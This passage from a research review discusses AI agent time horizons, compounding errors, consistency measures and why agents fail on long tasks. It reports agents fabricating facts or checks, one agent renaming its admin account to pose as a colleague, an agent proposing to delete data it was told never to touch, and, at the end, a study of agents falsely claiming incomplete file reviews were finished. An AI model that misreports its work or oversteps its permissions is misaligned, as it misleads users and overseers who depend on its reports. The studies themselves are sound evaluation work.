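A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, by all 12 scores they used. The estimates changed most for six models whose horizons METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

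This weakens the case that progress was steady in the GPT-4 era. Some of the rise in time horizons from four minutes in 2023 to an hour in early 2025 occurred in the flat region, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in minutes. The flat region cannot explain the rise since then, because the record horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards are all above 30 minutes, and the old and new success curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

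Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Horizon estimates do not use release dates, so the curve-fitting did not build the trend into the results. Nguyen and Fithian also rated the models' ability directly, without converting it to human time, and the rescaled ratings matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's plot may therefore be a better guide to the models' relative ability than to the length of tasks they can handle.

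The same problem could come back at longer task lengths. The data in this analysis stop at 30 hours, and there is no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty again rose more slowly with task length, horizons would rise sharply after a modest improvement in the models, whereas if it rose faster, horizons would stall even while models continued to improve. The tasks that METR added in November extend into this range, but their lengths will be hard to check because people would need days or weeks to do them.

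### Realism and training for the test

The graph circulates widely among researchers, engineers and businesspeople, often with the suggestion that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real jobs to support that conclusion.

METR largely agrees about the tasks, which it calls much "cleaner" than most valuable work. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside AI companies to argue that horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's estimates.

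Whether the growth carries over, even if the level does not, remains in dispute. METR's main evidence that it does is the similar exponential trends it found in other fields. Witkin replies in Transformer that those measurements share the flaws of the original. He says that many of the human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train hard for all of these benchmarks. Tests with the same weaknesses do not independently confirm one another.

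Unrealistic tasks, poor time estimates and training for the test do not weaken the evidence for growing time horizons equally. A flaw produces a false trend only if it gets worse from one generation of models to the next. Unrealistic tasks and poor time estimates affect old and new models alike, but training for the test could distort scores more with each generation if companies put more effort each year into the kinds of task that the benchmarks contain.

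Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* argues that training for particular skills could make horizons grow faster on METR's tasks than elsewhere. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that determined the horizons of late 2025, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. OpenAI had said it was training its Codex models for such skills. A company could buy or generate more training problems of the same kind, and solving one or two extra tasks would raise the horizon considerably. Goel doesn't accuse companies of aiming at METR's plot. They have commercial reasons to train for these skills, and the effect on horizons would be the same.

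The January task set partly resolves this. It has twice as many long tasks, so each one has less effect on the estimate. The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose slightly on the new set, whereas it would have fallen if it had depended on a few lucky successes. But all 73 added tasks came from HCAST, the same collection as most of the old ones. They show that the result was not a fluke of 14 tasks, but they don't show that it extends to work for which companies train less. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the acceleration it found may not apply where answers are hard to check.

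### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In 2025, it found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the computer-use horizon doubled every four months, it would take about two years to reach the mid-2025 software level. This estimate assumes that the growth rate for software also applies to computer use, which the software trend cannot establish.

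In some fields a time horizon may not mean much. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and questioned whether the measure was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of labour-market tasks. If models fail on many short tasks and succeed on many long ones, a task's length does little to predict whether a model can do it, even though researchers can still fit a curve to the data and calculate where it crosses 50%.

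Mathematical puzzles fit the method better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to Project Euler, a collection of problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. The study fitted METR's curve and one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. But the study describes its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not constants of the models, because they depend on the family of problems, on whose times count as the human baseline and on which attempts are available for each model.

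### Extending the line

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the trend in time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. A straight line would mean that horizons rise by the same number of minutes each year, while a hyperbolic curve would reach infinity at a definite date. METR saw no sign of the slowdown that would mark the upper part of an S-curve.

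A single exponential is harder to defend now because the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year, which it should not if growth is exponential. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's second task set. The curves fit the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so goodness of fit is not enough to choose between a forecast of steady growth and one of accelerating growth.

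Even if growth stays exponential, forecasts with different doubling times diverge quickly. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and a month of full-time work is 167 hours, models would need 3.8 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon. They would reach it in January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in June 2027 at 131 days, and in February 2028 at 196 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, these dates would be four to eight months later.

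## Error rates, consistency and how small errors add up

Suppose an airline's AI customer-service agent looks up a booking, reads the refund rules and issues a refund. Its "error rate" could mean any of four numbers. The per-step error rate is the chance that the agent gets one action or inference wrong, such as reading the fare, and doesn't correct it. The per-task error rate is the share of requests that end in failure, or one minus the success rate. Inconsistency can be measured only by repeating a request, since the agent might approve the same refund four times out of five and refuse it once. A harm-weighted error rate weights errors by the damage they do, so paying a stranger counts for more than misspelling a name.

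### How errors compound

Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that errors are independent of one another, and that the agent never repairs one. It gets through the first step with probability 1 − e, through two steps with probability (1 − e)², and through n steps with probability

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With e = 0.1% it is about 90%.

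Solving for n gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln s / ln(1 − e)

| Per-step error rate | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 223 |

For small error rates, halving the rate doubles the feasible length. People usually cite the formula as a reason for pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023, on similar assumptions, that models which generate text one token at a time are doomed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. A model that completes a 16-step task half the time gets each step right 95.8% of the time. To complete 32 steps at the same success rate, it needs 97.9% accuracy per step, and for 64 steps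 it needs 98.9%. A single-step benchmark would show these as shrinking gains, although each one doubles the length of task the model can complete.

### A long task with nothing difficult in it

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the per-step error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models did not need to plan or use outside knowledge, so any error was a failure to carry out known instructions.

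In the first experiment, all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Qwen3-32B's average error rate must therefore have been at least 4.5% per turn, and its accuracy fell as the runs went on.

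Accuracy could fall as a conversation grows simply because models tend to do worse with longer inputs. To separate that effect from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even the largest models, which were almost perfect when the history was free of errors, became less accurate as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to produce likely continuations of a text is more likely to continue an error-filled text with another error.

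Qwen3 reasoning models, which work through each turn in writing, were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may make them less likely to continue an existing pattern. They also started each turn without their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models too, but telling them to check their own work did not fully stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

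Written reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, managed at most six additions at 80% accuracy, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the compounding formula holds, GPT-5 left about one error uncorrected in every 10,000 additions, and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in every 1,900.

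These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Additions can be done in any order, so a model can group them, and the task has one right action at each step. An agent fixing software has many possible actions and several workable plans, and can often undo a mistake. The experiment still shows that a model's accuracy on one step may poorly predict its accuracy on the hundredth, at least when the model doesn't reason in writing.

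### From steps to minutes

Real tasks rarely divide into a known number of equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford instead measured tasks by how long a person would need to do them. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, would then be a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

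A constant failure rate also determines the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The first prediction is easy to check against METR's published figures.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | any | 0.32 |
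| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as cited by Ord | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, other published estimate | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

The two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie on either side of the prediction, so the prediction looked reasonable in 2025. It was already a little high for most AI models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The gap has since grown. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* fitted curves to ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on METR's second task set, and only one had a ratio above 0.25.

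A low ratio means that an agent fails short tasks more often, and completes very long ones more often, than a constant failure rate allows. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra number k for how the risk changes with time:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time and s sets the scale. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For people, k was about 0.37.

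METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly outside the data's range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull is a twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies.

### Why a low ratio doesn't prove recovery

If the measured risk of failure falls during a task, agents may be getting better at noticing and repairing their mistakes as they work. The same pattern can also arise when the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks.

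Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours, so the ratio of the first time to the second is 0.22. The overall failure rate falls over time, even though each task's rate is constant, because the difficult tasks account for most of the early failures. Beyond a few hours, nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks, so the success rate declines more slowly.

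Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that for every METR curve with a ratio of 0.25 or less, some mixture of constant-risk tasks would produce exactly the same curve. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not show how risk changes within each task, since even a perfectly measured curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises.

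The same doubt applies to the comparison with people. The human testers had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. At a constant error rate, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may recover better from their mistakes, or the stronger testers may account for most of the successes on long tasks.

### Success on every attempt

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how much of its failure belongs to the task and how much to chance. For this purpose Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

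C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 6 successes in 8 runs there are 28 possible pairs of runs, and 15 of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. A program checks that the final database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and that the agent told the customer both possible savings. The check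 can miss some faults, such as an agent that issues a return before the customer has confirmed it.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the rate at which it completed a task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. Yao and colleagues present this as a sign that the agents were fragile. It also shows that some tasks were much harder for GPT-4o than others. If it had completed every task with a probability of 61%, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Most of the tasks it could complete eight times in a row must have been tasks it rarely failed.

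A newer model, GPT-5, shows the same pattern on much longer tasks. METR examined how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The next table compares this with an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task. The table assumes that GPT-5 would keep succeeding or failing on the tasks where its results never varied, and that it has a 50% chance of success on each of the others.

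| | Even chance on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| All 3 attempts succeed (pass^3) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| All 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | 0.4% | 33% |
| At least 1 of 8 attempts succeeds | 99.6% | 67% |

Which agent is more useful depends on whether someone can check the results. If checking is easy and accurate, the user of the first agent can retry until an attempt passes, whereas retrying doesn't help with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always fails. Without a check, GPT-5 is far better because its successes and failures are more predictable.

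The thirds are approximate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six of METR's usual runs about half the time, so some tasks in the first group probably carry a real risk of failure. The pattern is still typical of METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by one model on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent and the time a task takes humans determined the chance of success.

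*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. The ratio is 1 if an agent gets the same outcome every time it attempts a given task. In the table above, the agent with an even chance on every task would get 0.25 and GPT-5 would get 0.75.

Reviewers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. Such errors can make an agent appear to fail consistently at something it does correctly. Newer versions include corrected shop and airline tasks and add banking tasks and voice calls. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports about 63 percentage points of room for improvement on the banking tasks with a single attempt, in results that include Claude Opus 4.7. This implies a best score of about 37%, without requiring repeated success.

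### What repeated runs say about risk within a task

Repeated runs also allow a better test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, four successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a four-hour task of the same kind. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. This holds even if tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

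*Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that measured this horizon in METR's data. The ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long, whereas a constant rate would make it 4 times as long. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than a constant rate would predict. If the risk fell during each task, the factor would be above 4, so this result counts against recovery as the explanation for the low ratios.

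One reading is that risk rises within a task, as it would if errors led to further errors. Another is that a task which takes people twice as long is often more than twice as hard for an AI agent. METR's data can't distinguish between these readings, because no task appears at several lengths. The evidence for rising risk is also fragile. Runs launched together may fail together, for example when a server breaks down, and would then agree more than independent runs do. In the second task set, the evidence for rising risk disappeared for all ten strongest models when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model.

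Recovering from mistakes could still greatly improve an agent's success rate. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps are left with an error, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Researchers have to read the records of individual runs to find out how often agents correct their mistakes.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, did this for 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude to annotate each record. The fatal error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

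The study's findings suggest that many failures were avoidable, because the agents often already had the information they needed. Since the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. The early errors also don't show that risk falls with time, because the annotator looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, and the run continued after it, sometimes at length.

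### Has consistency kept up with success?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into 12 measures.

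| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs per task, compared by result, actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and five rewordings of each task | Most models coped well with failures and formats; sensitivity to wording still varied widely |
| Predictability | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Confidence matched average success better; picking out likely failures improved only on τ-bench |
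| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated their severity | Fewer violations |

Over roughly two years of releases, success rates rose steadily while the combined reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Consistency of results stayed low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents usually took similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

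The runs differed even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Small rounding differences in the hardware, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change a token, and that changes the rest of the run. Companies often leave sampling on to get better results, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

The comparison with success rates needs care because of how the study scores consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five therefore loses almost all of its consistency on that task, though most users would probably prefer the new model. The measure separates consistency from ability,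 as its designers intended, but it can stay flat while pass^k rises. With five runs, an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task would still average 0.2.

This doesn't explain away the finding, because once a model solves most of a benchmark, further progress should turn mixed results into consistent successes and raise the score. The scoring also doesn't easily explain the sensitivity to rewording. Some agents coped with a failed tool but did worse when the same request was reworded, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading could lead to a completely different search.

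Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so reliability cannot be left to take care of itself. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since an agent that helps with brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time. A more serious limit is that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. They tested models only up to mid-2026, so the study does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. More such data may follow, because the Princeton leaderboard that includes *TAU-bench Airline* has stopped adding new models while its team concentrates on measuring reliability.

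### Weighting errors by harm

Two agents that manage files might both succeed at 80% of their tasks. One fails by putting documents in the wrong folder, the other by permanently deleting them. To capture the difference, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations:

expected harm = P(violation) × average severity

Minor violations have a severity of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and serious ones 1. On τ-bench, where the rules include checking the customer's identity, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

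An average can still hide serious failures. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks has an expected harm of 0.01, the same as one that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks. This weighting counts a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, which is hard to defend if the serious one is the loss of a company's database. Partly for this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall score and recommend treating any decline in it as a separate warning.

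Rare harms are also very hard to measure. Running each of 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs per model. If none of those runs contained a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and higher if repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome. By comparison, aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

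## How and why agents fail on long tasks

An agent that repeats a mistake can take 80 actions on a task that needs 20. Wang, Wen and colleagues, who annotated the 95 failed runs, warn that the length of a run often reflects the agent's errors. To find out whether agents fail because tasks are long, researchers need a measure of length that doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

The HORIZON benchmark, from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent needs to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has an intrinsic horizon of 8, starting with a search and ending at the checkout. An agent's mistakes don't change this number, even if it clicks the wrong filter 40 times.

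A long task doesn't necessarily require a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that a scaffold can summarize earlier steps so that a long task fits in a short window. A large window also doesn't give an agent lasting memory, because each session may start with no memory of earlier ones.

### Making tasks longer on purpose

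HORIZON starts with short tasks and lengthens them in two ways. In operating-system and database tasks, it inserts steps that no agent can skip, such as another permission check or filter. In web and simulated-robot tasks, it joins several short tasks together. The joined tasks also require some coordination, such as checking that the robot didn't knock over one object while stacking others. Each set of longer tasks includes all the shorter ones, and the kind of task and the scoring stay the same.

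The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on all four kinds of task. Success on robot tasks declined steeply from the start. On the other three, it held steady or fell gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on web tasks, while success rates on operating-system and database tasks stayed moderate for longer. After the drop, the two models scored almost equally badly on all but the robot tasks.

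The order in which agents started failing across fields is hard to interpret because the extensions differed in size. Each extension adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, but a second task to a web task. Both models also date from 2025, so current agents may well start failing at a different task length.

A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven types. Planning errors, forgotten instructions and lost information made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with one human expert's (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less well (κ = 0.61), so the boundaries between the types are not sharp.

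### Forty-six long tasks with partial credit

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that agents do entirely through typed commands. Many start with a deliberately broken project, such as a program that detects floods in satellite images, and the agent has to find and fix the faults. Others are games or reproductions of experiments.

Each task has several subtasks, and a program scores each one from 0 to 1. The task's score is the weighted average

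R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where rₖ is the score on subtask k and wₖ is its weight. An agent that finishes two of four equally weighted subtasks, half-finishes a third and never starts the fourth gets 0.625. A score of 0.95 counts as a pass.

The average run took 88.9 minutes, 9.8 million tokens and 239 rounds of acting and reading the result. The best model, xAI's Grok 4.5, passed only 28.3% of the tasks, and the mean across all 17 models was 6.4%. If a pass required full marks, these figures would be 19.6% and 3.2%.

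| Model | Tasks passed (of 46) | Rounds per task | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 197 | 75 | $11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 214 | 71 | $21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 208 | 73 | $21 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 314 | 90 | $6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 302 | 79 | $26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 188 | 93 | $10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 331 | 70 | $20 |

Weak models produce some of the longest runs. GPT-5.4 took almost 50% more rounds than GPT-5.5 and cost more, but passed only one task, compared with seven for GPT-5.5.

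A pass rate leaves out partial progress. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed, 241 scored below 0.05, and the other 491 made some progress without passing. Of those 491, 90 scored at least 0.75. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but scored at least 0.75 on five.

The pass rates are low partly because of the benchmark's design. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were hard for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to complete within 90 minutes, and gave agents the same time limit, so the benchmark also measures speed. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 15.2% of these long tasks, while it scored 85.77% with the same scaffold, Terminus 2, on the difficult but generally much shorter terminal tasks in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

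These results, from a version dated 14 October 2026, include no Claude or GPT-6 models, so they can't show how far the leading models of late 2026 have closed the gap.

### One failed run from the first wrong step

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run from a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

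The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressing that person as Alex, and waited for an answer. Two of the screens it saw contained evidence of the mistake, but it never reacted. It spent 81 of its 98 actions reporting that it was still waiting. After 22 minutes the run ended with nothing copied, no server running and the account still under the wrong name.

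Most of this run was waiting. Only two actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Restarting the agent from a point saved before the error would let it retry the task but would not restore the account's name.

The run is an illustration from outside the sample of 95, in which no action was found to have harmed an outside system. In that sample the errors entered at these points:

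| Where the error entered | Runs |
|---|---|
| Carrying out an action | 34 |
| Planning or choosing an action | 24 |
| Receiving the task | 13 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking the work | 9 |
| Trying to recover | 4 |
| Finishing | 1 |

In 40 runs the agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In another 25 it made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed. Ten of the 13 errors at the start came from teams in which a managing agent passed on a garbled or different task, so the other agents never saw the real question.

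People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. The new annotation placed the origin of the failure earlier in 37 of them, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption. In 11 runs it placed the origin later. The annotator was a language model and most of the agents were older systems, but a larger study of coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. In 1,794 annotated runs by seven frontier models, failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover.

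Some failures came from the systems around the agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one part of the public collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection attributes most of these failures to other agents, usually the one browsing the web.

### Losing earlier information

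When an agent's history outgrows its context window, the scaffold has to delete or summarize some of it, and a detail needed later may be lost. An agent can also overlook information that is still in the window. In one of HORIZON's examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database. Much later, while cleaning up, the agent proposes deleting an index there, even though the instruction is still in its context.

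*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which web agents' success rate fell from 40% to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came after a longer history, even though the relevant information was still available. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Software agents in long conversations also reread files and repeated commands that had already failed, which added more text to the context window.

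One remedy, context-folding, gives each subtask its own branch of the conversation and replaces the branch with a short summary when the subtask is done. This keeps the main history short, but the agent depends on the summary being right.

Newer models probably forget fewer details during long tasks. The best ones can now run a simulated business for a year without collapsing, which earlier models often could not do. This evidence is indirect, though, because a business can make money even if the model running it forgets some details.

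### Keeping to a bad plan

A wrong assumption in a plan affects every later step that relies on it. When something goes wrong, agents often change their next action but keep the assumption, so the same problem returns in another form. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents responded to the error in 34 of their 95 failed runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four of those responses removed at least part of the error.

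By their estimate, returning to a saved state, a common remedy in software, would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was wrong, and the restarted agent would have followed it again. They suggest making agents check their beliefs against the environment before acting, but have not tested how many failures this would prevent.

Newer models can still get stuck for hours. In a 141-hour test in the video game Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system. But Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that after an explosion destroyed its equipment and its saved return point, the model did little except farm potatoes for several hours. This was a single run, so it can't show how common the problem is.

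### Failing to check work and stopping too early

On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the tests an agent can see cover only file formats, basic commands and a few simple examples. Most of the marks depend on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. An agent that stops checking once the visible tests pass will miss any errors its work produces on these harder inputs. The 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95 outnumbered the passes almost two to one, which suggests that final checks often determine whether a run passes.

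Outside checks can help agents a great deal. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and that adding programs and critics to check the plans raised this to about 65%. Such programs need rules that someone can write down, which is easier for a travel budget than for a research report. Making many attempts does not replace these checks, because the agent must still identify which attempts succeeded, and a study of ten leading agents found that they could not do so reliably.

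Poor checking also leads agents to stop early. Li and colleagues examined 660 unsuccessful runs and found that the agent had stopped by itself in 124 of them. Fourteen of those 124 runs had a score of at least 0.75. On one task, seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left.

The Kimi models show signs of improvement. When Kimi K2.6 stopped early, its average score was 0.11, so it had barely begun the tasks it abandoned. When Kimi K2.7 Code stopped early, its average was 0.51. It still misjudged when it was finished, but it had done much more of the work.

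### Running out of budget

Of the 660 unsuccessful runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 518 (about 79%) ended because time ran out. Each model's timed-out runs had an average score between 0.10 and 0.35, so most were not close to success. The agents got many individual steps right, but they spent too long exploring or repeating checks and didn't produce a finished result.

More time alone may not help much. Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, about twice as long as most of the other models, and passed one task. This was not a controlled comparison, and a stronger model might use the extra time better. GPT-5.5's results are better evidence of progress, because it passed more tasks than GPT-5.4 in slightly less time and with far fewer rounds.

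### Reporting unfinished work as done

An unfinished job does more damage when the agent says it is complete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to look for security faults in a billing service. Each collection fitted into the models' context windows, and nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The researchers compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

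In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five.

The false claims also concealed defects that the agents had missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial.

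The next table shows the three Claude and three GPT models. The last column is the share of incomplete reviews in which the model either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap.

| Model | Opened every file | Misleading, all runs | Misleading, incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
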